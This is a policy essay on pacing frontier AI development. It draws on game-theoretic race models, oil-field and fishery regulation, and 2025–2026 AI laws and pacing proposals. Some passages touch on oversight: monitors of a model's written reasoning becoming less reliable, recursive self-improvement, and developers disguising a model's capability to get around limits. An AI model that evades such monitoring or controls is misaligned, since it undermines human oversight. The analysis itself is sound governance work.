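Some proposals offer protection from liability as a reward. Under one, a company that joins a certified private standards body would be protected from lawsuits, but all members could lose that protection if one member's lapse caused the body to lose its certificate. Members would then have a reason to watch one another. The protection is a separate benefit for those who do their share, as in Olson's theory, and it might attract companies that expect many ordinary lawsuits. But a developer that could not pay the damages from a catastrophe would gain little from protection against those claims, and catastrophe is the harm that pacing is meant to prevent.

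### Promises that wait for the others

Developers could also sign a contract that binds nobody until enough of them have signed, so a company takes no risk by signing first. Several developers have made an informal version of this offer, saying they would slow down if their rivals do, but they face no penalty for going back on it.

It is harder to say how many signatures are enough. In a five-developer version of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 4 if all pace and 2 if all race, while a lone racer gets 5 and leaves the others with 1. If the contract needs all five signatures, no developer gains by refusing, just as with two developers. If four are enough, the fifth developer gets 5 by staying out, so each would prefer that the other four sign. Those four would then get 1 each, instead of the 2 they would have gotten if the contract had never taken effect.

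The contract therefore can't take effect until every developer strong enough to undermine it has signed, which gives each of them a veto. Even a developer that would prefer a slower pace can threaten not to sign in order to get better terms.

### What simulations show about promises and penalties

No AI companies have signed such a contract, so the evidence comes from simulations. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, has modelled the AI race in a series of papers. The first, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), models two teams competing to finish a number of development steps. At each step, a team either works safely or skips precautions and moves s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that always skips precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

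Winnings here are measured per round of the race and scaled so that the whole prize is worth 10 at safe speed. If s = 1.5 and p = 60%, a careless team racing a careful one wins the whole prize at 1.5 times the speed, which is worth 15, but keeps it only 40% of the time, for an average of 6. Two careless teams split that average and get 3 each. The small costs and earnings along the way hardly matter if the race is short and the prize is large.

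| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A is unsafe** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Han and colleagues did not assume that teams reason their way to the best choice. They simulated a population of 100 teams that meet in pairs, tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally try something at random. Carelessness spreads if it earns more on average against an even mixture of careful and careless teams. That gives two cutoffs:

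- Two careful teams earn more than two careless ones when p > 1 − 1/s, or 33% at this speed.
- Careful conduct spreads by imitation when p > 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%.

Between 33% and 78%, the teams would all be better off being careful, but they end up careless. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and conclude that a short race needs regulation only there. Above 78%, teams are careful without a regulator, although this upper zone disappears as the number of teams grows. Below 33%, a rule that stopped teams from taking risks would lower their earnings.

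Part of the dilemma zone is an assurance game. At a 70% risk, a careless team gets only 4.5 against a careful one, so a team would be careful if it were sure its rival would be too. Carelessness still spreads, because a careful team gets nothing if its rival is careless.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) then let careful teams punish careless ones by slowing them down, which also slowed the punishers somewhat. A real company might do this by reporting a rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Punishment reduced carelessness in the dilemma zone. But where it slowed the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppressed risk-taking below the 33% cutoff. At a 20% risk, two careless teams would earn 6 each and two careful ones 5, so punishment that makes both teams careful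 lowers each team's payoff by 1. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewarding careful teams avoided over-regulation, but was usually less effective than punishment in the dilemma zone.

A regulator that knew how risky the technology was could avoid over-regulation by punishing only in the dilemma zone. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a scheme that works without that knowledge. In their scheme, the two teams may promise to be safe before each race, and the promise counts only if both make it. If a team then breaks its promise, its rival or an outside institution punishes it. If either team declines to promise, both may take any risk they like.

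The earlier figures show why this works. At a 60% risk, two teams that promise get 5 each, but if either refuses, both race and get 3, so both promise. At a 20% risk, they get 5 by promising and 6 by refusing, so they refuse, and nobody punishes them. In the simulations, this scheme reduced carelessness in the dilemma zone without suppressing it where the teams gained from it. The scheme needed punishment to work, and when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some teams promised safety and cheated.

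*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares no penalties, penalties for all careless teams, and penalties only for teams that break a promise. The last works best, which appears to strongly support contracts over a law on everyone, but the result depends on several assumptions that fit AI badly.

**The model counts only the teams' earnings.** In the main version a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk, and in an extension it also hurts the other teams, but neither includes harm to the public. If a disaster also did harm to outsiders worth ten times the prize, the same arithmetic would make careful development better for everyone taken together at any risk above about 3%, instead of 33%. Most of what the model treats as over-regulation would then protect bystanders, and two developers that both refused to promise would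 be doing harm.

Han and colleagues study commitments between two teams and leave commitments among many teams to later work. If one of two teams refuses, only the other has to race in response, but with five developers, a single refusal undoes the agreement for all of them.

**Everyone can see who cheats.** A punisher needs to know that its rival skipped precautions, which nobody can yet verify between AI companies.

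*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models for concentrating on races in which the winner takes everything, when several advanced AI systems might coexist. Restraint would be easier if the prize for coming first were smaller.

These are also simulations of imaginary teams, and nobody has observed companies behaving this way. The simulated teams copy one another at random over many generations, which a handful of real developers don't do. When people play a similar game, the level of risk matters less than the formulas imply. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, unsafe development was again 1.5 times as fast. Some participants faced a maximum disaster risk of 60% and others 90%, on either side of the 78% cutoff, though the payoffs differed from those in Han's first model. The two groups chose the unsafe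 option equally often. Their choices depended more on their opponent's last move, which suggests that people would respond to visible restraint by a rival even if they misjudged the danger.

A law can also be too weak. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. A low safety requirement can lead the first company to cut its spending on safety, which makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. A well-chosen requirement can make the product safer and both companies richer, because it guarantees a commitment that neither could credibly make alone, so companies in that position would want regulation.

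### Which alternatives still need the state?

The alternatives differ in how much state force they need.

| Arrangement | Who enforces it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry regulator with compulsory membership | The state, against every developer | Capture by its members |
| Compulsory insurance | The state, against every developer | Losses too large to insure |
| Liability | Courts, after harm occurs | Companies that can't pay |
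| Conditional contract | Courts, against those who signed | One strong developer that refuses |
| Fear of a rival's retaliation | The rivals | Secret progress |
| Self-government and information-sharing | The members | Newcomers, and any request that costs a lot |
| Race to the top | Customers and recruits | Safety measures that outsiders can't judge |

The first two are binding laws, even though they are called something else. The last three don't require state force. They can support precautions that require little sacrifice, and perhaps short pauses, but they are weakest when a developer can gain a lasting lead by cheating in secret.

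The conditional contract is the best challenge to the claim that only binding law would work. It needs courts, inspectors and an antitrust exemption, but no law requiring developers to slow down. However, one strong developer can defeat it by refusing to sign, and if that developer also couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, the threat of a lawsuit won't restrain it either. To stop that developer, the state would have to impose a rule on it without its consent.

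## What do oil fields and fisheries show about ending a race by law?

American governments have imposed rules on unwilling competitors in oil fields since the 1920s and in fisheries for almost as long. In both industries, firms raced to take a shared resource before their rivals could, and the early rules slowed one part of the race but sped up another.

### Why neighbors drilled too many wells

Underground oil flows toward any well drilled into the rock that holds it, often from beneath someone else's land. American courts applied the rule of capture, under which oil belongs to whoever first brings it to the surface. A producer who leaves oil in the ground may lose it to the neighbors, so everyone drills many wells and pumps fast.

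Fast pumping also leaves less oil for everyone. Gas dissolved in the oil helps push it upward. When pressure drops too quickly, the gas escapes, and much of the remaining oil thickens and stays in the rock. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins 1984) reports a federal board's estimate from the 1920s that competing producers recovered only 20–25% of the oil in a field, while controlled pumping could have recovered 85–90%. On the Hendrick field in West Texas, one well for every 80 acres would have drained the oil quickly, but producers drilled eight, wasting the $57,000 that each of the extra seven cost.

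One remedy was prorationing, setting a total output for the field and dividing it among the producers as quotas. Libecap and Wiggins compared prorationing on the five largest fields discovered in Oklahoma and Texas between 1926 and 1935. They scored each field's concentration by squaring every firm's share of the wells, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. A field with four equal firms scores 4. If one firm owns 70% of the wells and the other three own 10% each, the field scores 1.9.

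| Field | Score when producers first bargained | Private agreement | What made producers comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | After two months | The agreement itself |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | After one month | The agreement at first, state quotas later |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | None | State quotas |
| Seminole | 14.0 | None | State quotas |
| East Texas | 64.6 | None | Troops in 1931, federal rules in 1933 |

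The Yates oil field in Texas comes closest to refuting the claim that only binding law can hold back a race. Its producers agreed on total output, well spacing and quotas, and hired an umpire to catch cheats. They held output below 150,000 barrels a day, though their wells could have pumped many times that. Within a year they asked the state to enforce the agreement, but only because they feared antitrust prosecution. The state changed the quota formula to count wells in addition to acreage, and firms promptly drilled 51 more wells for $750,000. The private agreement was therefore less wasteful than the law that replaced it, though it ran too briefly to show whether it would have lasted.

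Five equally strong AI developers would score 5, the same as Oklahoma City. The agreement there weakened as 57 more firms arrived, most of them with fewer than five wells. A well in East Texas cost about $26,000 and a frontier model costs billions, so an agreement among AI developers should face fewer newcomers. But Yates and Oklahoma City each began with one firm that held about two-thirds of the field or more. Such a firm gains from its own restraint even if the others do little, and no AI developer is that dominant.

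The big oil firms behaved as Olson's theory of small groups predicts. In July 1931 Oklahoma City producers voluntarily shut 365 wells, nearly half the field, and five of the ten largest firms owned 212 of those wells. The trade press named 16 firms that broke the quotas or challenged them in court, and all 16 were small.

### East Texas, 1930–35

East Texas had too many small producers for either a contract or a state law to work. Drillers found the field in October 1930. It was shallow, cheap to drill and split among many landowners, and by early 1933 it had more than 1,000 firms and 10,000 wells. The price of crude fell from about a dollar a barrel to as little as ten cents.

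The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil, set production quotas from April 1931. Producers ignored them or sued, often successfully. In August the governor declared martial law and sent troops to close the field, and he closed it again in December 1932. Output still peaked at more than a million barrels a day in May 1933.

The Commission also set quotas by well, not by acre or firm. In September 1931 each well could produce 225 barrels a day, so an owner who drilled a new well got that much more, taken from everybody else's allowance. Small firms drilled more densely than large ones, and the Commission had to keep cutting the quota, to 37 barrels by December 1932. Texas law allowed 40 barrels for wells that needed pumping, so some owners paid $3,500 to put pumps on wells that flowed without them. A congressional committee later counted 23,000 unnecessary wells on the field, which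 cost about $600 million at $26,000 each. Engineers testified that 3,000 wells would have been enough.

The Commission had chosen the formula knowingly. Quotas by acreage would have ended the extra drilling, but they would also have taken away the advantage of small firms, which held 85% of the leases. Libecap and Wiggins conclude that concessions like this were necessary to get any limit at all.

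Texas also could not stop illegal oil once it had left the state. In 1933 the federal government banned interstate shipments of "hot oil", oil produced above state quotas. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in January 1935 because Congress had given the president too much discretion. A month later Congress passed the Connally Act, which restored the ban on firmer legal ground. Texas still decided how much each producer could pump, and federal officials could demand a certificate that a shipment was lawful. Inspectors could therefore check pipelines and railways, which were fewer and easier to watch than thousands of wells.

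Even this wasteful system was probably better than none. The economist Morris Adelman estimated in 1964 that prorationing raised production costs by $4 billion a year. Industry sources in the late 1940s credited quotas in four states with saving $10 billion a year by preventing unnecessary wells, though the industry had reason to praise the quotas because they kept prices up.

### Why producers would not share a field

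Unitization goes further than prorationing. One firm operates the whole field, and the others take a share of the costs and revenues, so nobody gains by draining a neighbor's oil. Trade journals of the 1940s estimated that early unitization could increase recovery from some kinds of field two to five times. Yet by 1947 producers had fully unitized only 12 of some 3,000 American fields.

Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, explain why producers turned down so much money. A unit has to fix each firm's share permanently, because once one operator runs the field nobody can tell which lease a barrel would have come from. The shares depend on how much oil lies under each lease, and each firm's engineers know their own part of the field best. A firm that believes the public estimate undervalues its lease holds out for more, and every firm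 has reason to claim this whether or not it is true. On the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60–100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. Small firms with one good lease held out most, since a large firm that lost on one lease would usually gain on its others.

Governments answered with different laws. In 1945 Oklahoma let its regulator force every firm into a unit once firms holding 85% of the acreage had agreed, and it lowered the threshold to 63% in 1951. Texas required unanimity. On federal land, where most of Wyoming's oil lies, the government encouraged firms to form units by majority before anyone had drilled. Nobody knew yet who had the best lease, so the firms could split the revenue by acreage with little argument.

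| | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When firms bargained | Usually before drilling | After development | After development |
| Agreement needed | A majority | 63% from 1951 | All |
| Output from fully unitized fields, 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| Output from fully unitized fields, 1960 | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Output from fully unitized fields, 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

Part of the gap comes from the age and size of the fields, not the law, because these also affect how easy a field is to unitize. After allowing for both, Libecap and Wiggins still attribute a 14-percentage-point lead over Texas in 1975 to Oklahoma's rules, and a 59-point lead to the federal rules. Of 261 Oklahoma units in one sample, 134 formed without everyone's consent.

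The table makes compulsion look somewhat more effective than it was, because it leaves out partial units, in which only some of a field's firms had joined forces. In 1971 the 15 largest partial units in Texas produced 26% of the state's oil. Fully unitized fields produced another 14%, for a total of 40%, compared with 35% from full units in Oklahoma. Weaver (1986) also describes how Texas achieved substantial unitization despite being, by then, the only producing state without a compulsory law. But the partial units were much less efficient. On the Slaughter field in West Texas, 28 separate units spent about $156 million on 427 wells whose only purpose was to keep oil from crossing the boundaries between them.

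Smith and Libecap (2001) argue in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* that forcing owners to run a field as a single unit can leave some of them worse off if the field holds both oil and gas.

### A catch limit that made fishing more frantic

Fishing crews also own their catch only once they have it aboard, and the obvious law limits the total catch. Suppose regulators allow 1,000 tons a year and close the season when the fleet reaches it. Ten boats that each catch a ton a day take 100 days and get 100 tons each. If one owner buys a more powerful boat that catches two tons a day, the season shrinks to 91 days, and that owner lands 182 tons while the others land 91 each. If every owner does the same, the season lasts 50 days and each boat is back to 100 tons, but every owner has to pay for a more powerful boat.

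*A Model of Regulated Open Access Resource Use* (Homans and Wilen, 1997) describes the North Pacific halibut fishery. In the model, regulators choose a catch that keeps the stock safe, then set the length of the season according to how much the fleet can catch. Owners keep adding capacity until the profit is gone, so the limit can protect the fish without making the fishery profitable.

Alaska's halibut season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980 (Kotlarov 2018, *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*). By the late 1980s, thousands of boats raced each other for two or three days a year. Crews went out in bad weather and damaged the fish, and the fleet regularly exceeded the catch limit because regulators could not stop it in time.

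In 1995 the government replaced the race with individual quotas. Each holder received a fixed share of the year's total and could catch it at any time in the season, which ran from March to November (Knapp, *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*). Holders could sell their shares within limits, and many did. By 2010 the number of boats had fallen from 2,057 to 1,090, and the number of people holding shares from 4,829 to 2,772, according to *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish*. Kotlarov notes that researchers cite the program as one cause of the decline of remote fishing villages.

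Economists call such quotas catch shares, and halibut might have been an unusually good case for them. To find out, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith compared 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that did not, in a *Nature* paper they discuss in *Slowing the race to fish*. The comparison helps separate the effect of catch shares from other reasons a season can lengthen, such as a change in demand. Using monthly landings, they found that catch shares lengthened the season by about a month on average (KPBS's *The Race To Fish Slows Down* (2017)).

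Despite the average, the season became shorter in some fisheries. These mostly involved cheaper species that crews catch alongside more valuable ones. Because crews had a secure share of the valuable fish, they could take their time catching those and rush to catch the others. The sample left out the Bering Sea crab fishery, famous for its dangerous races, because that fishery lacked monthly data.

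*Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, a follow-up by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, found mixed effects on prices in the same 39 fisheries. The evidence that catch shares slow the race is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make crews richer.

The law-review article *Property and Fisheries* points out that somebody outside the market still has to set the total catch before it can be divided into shares. Catch shares therefore don't replace government with private property, even though they sound as if they do.

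### Where the law stopped at a border

Before 1976, American fishing law applied only within 12 miles of shore, and boats of any nation could fish beyond that. The United States made agreements with Japan and the Soviet Union to limit catches of some species off Alaska, but Pautzke and Oliver (1997) write in *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program* that joining was voluntary and compliance was hard to enforce. Halibut stocks declined. In 1976 Congress extended American control to 200 miles and shut out foreign fleets, which let the halibut recover quickly. But the law did not stop American boats from racing each other for the catch, and as the domestic fleet grew, the season shrank from months to days.

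No country could do the same for the "Donut Hole", a patch of the central Bering Sea more than 200 miles from any coast. Fleets from several countries took more than a million tons of pollock a year there in the late 1980s, and by 1992 there was almost nothing left to catch. A 1994 treaty stopped the fishing too late, and the stock has not recovered enough for the fishery to reopen.

Some countries that share an oil or gas field have agreed on how to develop it, and others have not. Britain and Norway agreed in 1976 to develop the Frigg gas field in the North Sea as a single unit. Iraq and Kuwait had no such agreement over the Rumaila oil field, and Iraq's accusation that Kuwait was stealing its oil was one of the grievances it announced before invading in 1990. Britain and Norway had courts, good relations and a field they could survey, which are more favorable conditions than any AI treaty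 between the United States and China would have.

A country can sometimes end a race within its own borders without losing out to a neighbor that keeps racing. British Columbia introduced individual halibut quotas in 1991, four years before Alaska. Canadian crews could then sell most of their fish fresh while Alaskan crews had to freeze theirs, and the premium for Canadian halibut over Alaskan rose from 15% to 70%. Alaskan boats could not take the fish that Canadians left in the water, because a joint commission limited the catch on each side. A national AI law would lack this protection, since no comparable body limits developers in other countries.

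### What carries over to AI

**Deciding who gets what share matters as much as setting the limit.** A limit on AI affects developers' relative positions even if it doesn't assign shares. Suppose capability had a score, with the leading developer at 100 and a follower at 50. A law that let everyone improve by 20% a year would put them at 120 and 60 after a year, widening the gap. A law that stopped everyone at 120 would let the follower catch up. The leader should prefer the first law and the follower the second, even if both want to slow down. A limit on the industry's total computing power, with no shares, would be worse than either, because developers would rush to use it up, as halibut crews did with their total catch limit.

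Limits also push competition toward whatever they don't cover. When Texas capped output per well, producers drilled more wells. If a law capped the computing power used for training, developers would put more effort into better algorithms and into improving models after training. The cap would slow the race somewhat, but part of it would continue through these other methods.

**Discussing a limit can speed up the race.** The fishery council for Alaska took 14 years to agree on quotas. Pautzke and Oliver report that whenever it considered closing a fishery, boats poured in to establish a record of fishing, since past catches would decide who got a permit. When the council proposed a halibut moratorium in 1983, the White House budget office objected and noted that talk of limits had been drawing in speculators since 1978. An AI developer that expects the law to exempt existing models, or to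 set its allowance by its past training runs, has the same reason to train a larger model now. Congress could base allowances on training done before the debate began, though Pautzke and Oliver report that federal lawyers doubted such cutoff dates were legal in fisheries.

**Large firms often support binding rules, but usually on terms that suit them.** Oklahoma's large oil companies lobbied for compulsory unitization, while its small ones opposed it. Opposition faded after earlier rules on well spacing had removed most of the small firms' special advantages, and in 1951 the legislature lowered the required majority with little controversy. In East Texas, four of the largest firms offered to support any quota bill, whatever its formula. These cases support the theory that a company can sincerely want a law that binds itself, as Amodei says Anthropic does. They also fit the suspicion that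 large companies favor laws their small rivals can't afford, although in Texas the small firms got the better terms.

Libecap and Wiggins found that the firms that refused private agreements also blocked effective laws. This is the hardest finding for the collective-action argument, which holds that a law is needed because contracts fail. Whatever makes a developer refuse a contract also makes it lobby against the statute. A legislature can overrule a holdout, as Oklahoma's did. Under a 63% rule like Oklahoma's, four of five equally strong developers could bind the fifth. In Texas, where thousands of small producers could vote and lobby, no compulsory law ever passed. AI developers are few, but they are far richer than those producers and can count on a president who opposes pacing.

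Newcomers also weaken support for restraint among those already in the race. *Learning How to Fish* (2013) explains that New England's trawlermen resisted catch cuts partly because many people held unused permits and would return to take the fish if stocks recovered. A leading AI developer has the same objection to a law that slows only the leaders.

On federal land, oil firms agreed easily while nobody knew who had the rich lease, which offers some hope that AI developers could agree early too. Developers already know roughly who has the most computing power and the best models, so part of that opportunity has passed. But they don't yet know which of them will make the next breakthrough, and agreement will be harder once they do.

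### Where the analogy breaks down

Officials could count barrels and fish, but enforcing the quotas in East Texas still took troops. Alaska's halibut crews must give notice before landing and sell to registered buyers, who report each sale. Regulators can count chips in a similar way, but no agreed unit exists for measuring a model's capability.

AI developers might also use up a different kind of resource, which is the time that researchers need to make models controllable and that everyone else needs to prepare. Oil that one producer pumps is no longer available to its neighbor, but one developer's new model doesn't use up anyone else's ability to build one. Restraint in an oil field benefits the firms that practice it, sometimes giving them several times as much oil. The whole world shares the safety gained from restraint in AI, so developers have less to gain from it than oil producers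 had, and a law would have to require more of them.

Another difference is that a disaster from AI might come without the kind of warnings these industries had. Halibut crews could see the season shorten year by year, and oil engineers could measure the pressure dropping, so both had evidence that racing was costing them money. Texas and Alaska repeatedly fixed their laws, but nobody could do that after such a disaster.

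Finally, ideas are harder to keep from rivals than fish. A 200-mile zone kept foreign boats away from halibut, but a training method can cross any border in a published paper, with an employee who changes jobs, or through model outputs that a competitor copies. This makes it harder for a law to stop developers outside its jurisdiction from catching up. It also reduces what a developer gains by racing, since a lead that rivals can copy within months is worth much less than an oil field that nobody else can drain.

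## Should the law set safety standards or limit speed?

A legislature that wants to slow the AI race has to choose carefully what it regulates, because a limit on one thing can shift competition to another. For example, producers drilled more wells after Texas capped the output of each one, and the halibut season shrank to a few days after Alaska capped the catch. A legislature could set a safety floor, which is a minimum standard of testing, security or safeguards that every developer must meet, however fast it moves. It could also set a pace limit, which restricts how fast or how far capabilities may advance. California, New York and the European Union have all legislated safety floors. The leading developers did not propose detailed pace limits until November 2026.

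### How each rule changes a race

Suppose two developers are on course to release new models on the same day. The first to release earns $10 billion and the second $4 billion, and if they tie they earn $7 billion each. A safety floor makes each spend $1 billion on testing. Either developer can also sprint, which costs another $2 billion and gets its model out a month sooner. These are their profits in billions, with A's first:

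| | B keeps its normal pace | B sprints |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its normal pace** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A sprints** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

Sprinting earns A $1 billion more whatever B does, so both sprint and end up with $4 billion each instead of $6 billion. The cost of testing doesn't affect the choice, because A pays it in all four outcomes. Both would still sprint if the safety floor cost $3 billion. The floor stops either developer from winning by skipping tests, but being first is worth as much as before.

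Now suppose the law limits pace by barring anyone from releasing a model this capable until a date when both developers would be ready anyway. Finishing early then brings no advantage. A developer that sprints makes 4 and one that keeps its normal pace makes 6, so neither sprints.

This works only if the state can tell how capable a model is. Let q be the chance that a sprinter passes its model off as a weaker one and releases it early. A developer that sprints then gains 3q on average and loses 2, so sprinting is worthwhile when q is above two-thirds. If the first developer earned 13 and the second 1, that threshold would fall to one-third. The state therefore has to measure capability more accurately when being first is more valuable.

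### The floors now in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeds 10^26. Companies that develop such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before they release a new model, they must publish a report on its risks. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. But the law doesn't set a required level of safety. Each developer writes its own standard, and the state can fine it for falling short.

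New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's in June 2025. The RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its main addition to California's rules is a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

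The European Union's AI Act requires more. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Every developer must document its models, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer must test such a model, including by simulating attacks on it, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, but developers don't need its approval to release one.

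None of the three laws requires a model to pass an outside test before release, which is the main thing Amodei asked for in June. He said then that Anthropic had previously supported only disclosure because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and rules written too early might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to test for, and would let either a government agency or private testers under government inspection run the tests. He also wants protection against political favoritism, since officials could block releases for bad reasons.

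### What a compute threshold misses

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models a law covers because developers can estimate it before training starts and auditors can check it against chip records. But developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. If it fell fivefold each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in one year would need 2 × 10^25 the next and 4 × 10^24 the year after. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would offset about 17 months of progress at that rate.

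The gap is already large. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to a Chinese trade report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) states that this count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and concludes that unmonitored clusters of chips may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more.

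Under the compute threshold, Anthropic would therefore not have had to file a release report with California for most of its 2026 models. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had also left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects that threshold to burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

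Lowering the compute threshold would restore the coverage of minimum safety standards for a while, but compute would still be a poor way to limit the pace of development. A law capping training runs at 10^26 operations would not have constrained most of the models Anthropic built this year.

### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

Amodei's speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which build still better ones. After finishing a frontier model, a developer would have to wait before using it to help build the next. Amodei wants the law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh, citing Reuters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily started with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time.

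A wait of this kind hardly matters in a slow race and matters a great deal in a fast one. Suppose each model does all the work of building its successor, and starts only when the wait is over. The table shows how many generations a developer could complete in a year:

| Time a model needs to build its successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
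| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 4 |

A 90-day wait would limit the chain to at most about four generations a year, however good the models become at research. In practice, staff and older models would keep working during the wait, so it would slow progress less than these figures suggest.

The other attraction of a time-based rule is that it is easy to check. The state needs to know when a model was finished and what the developer used it for, but it doesn't need an exact measure of the model's capability. Definitions would still be a problem. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training ends, and a nearly finished model may be almost as useful for research as a finished one. A developer could also claim that a new model doesn't advance the frontier, or that its work on company software isn't capabilities research.

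Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the voluntary 14-day wait absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI would need six more generations to become dangerously capable once self-improvement takes off. Six voluntary waits would total 84 days, and six of the proposed legal waits would total 360 to 540 days. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants to stop the car, while Amodei wants to slow it. Amodei's reasons for not stopping are the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that developers can build it safely. Amodei called the six-week postponement of Anthropic's next model "very substantial" (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks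 a speed limit*), so by his own standard the legal wait would not be trivial.

### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable models become, as measured by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 0.69 for a perplexity of 2. They measure it at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

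On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores and argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting text well (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable.

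Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious developers would not fall behind. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

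OpenAI's scores cover 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of the evaluation group METR found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Some of this acceleration might be a measurement artifact, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. If it is real, models would reach a limit set at a given score much sooner than the earlier trend implied.

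Loss per token isn't directly comparable across developers, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If the first divides the page into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70. If the second divides it into 140, its loss per token is 0.50, and it looks far more advanced. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. Measuring loss per character on a common text would fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could build a shared test set fairly easily.

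### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own scores in return, but listed three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them in full.

Perplexity doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks such as coding and mathematics, and the training reinforces whatever earns a good grade. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

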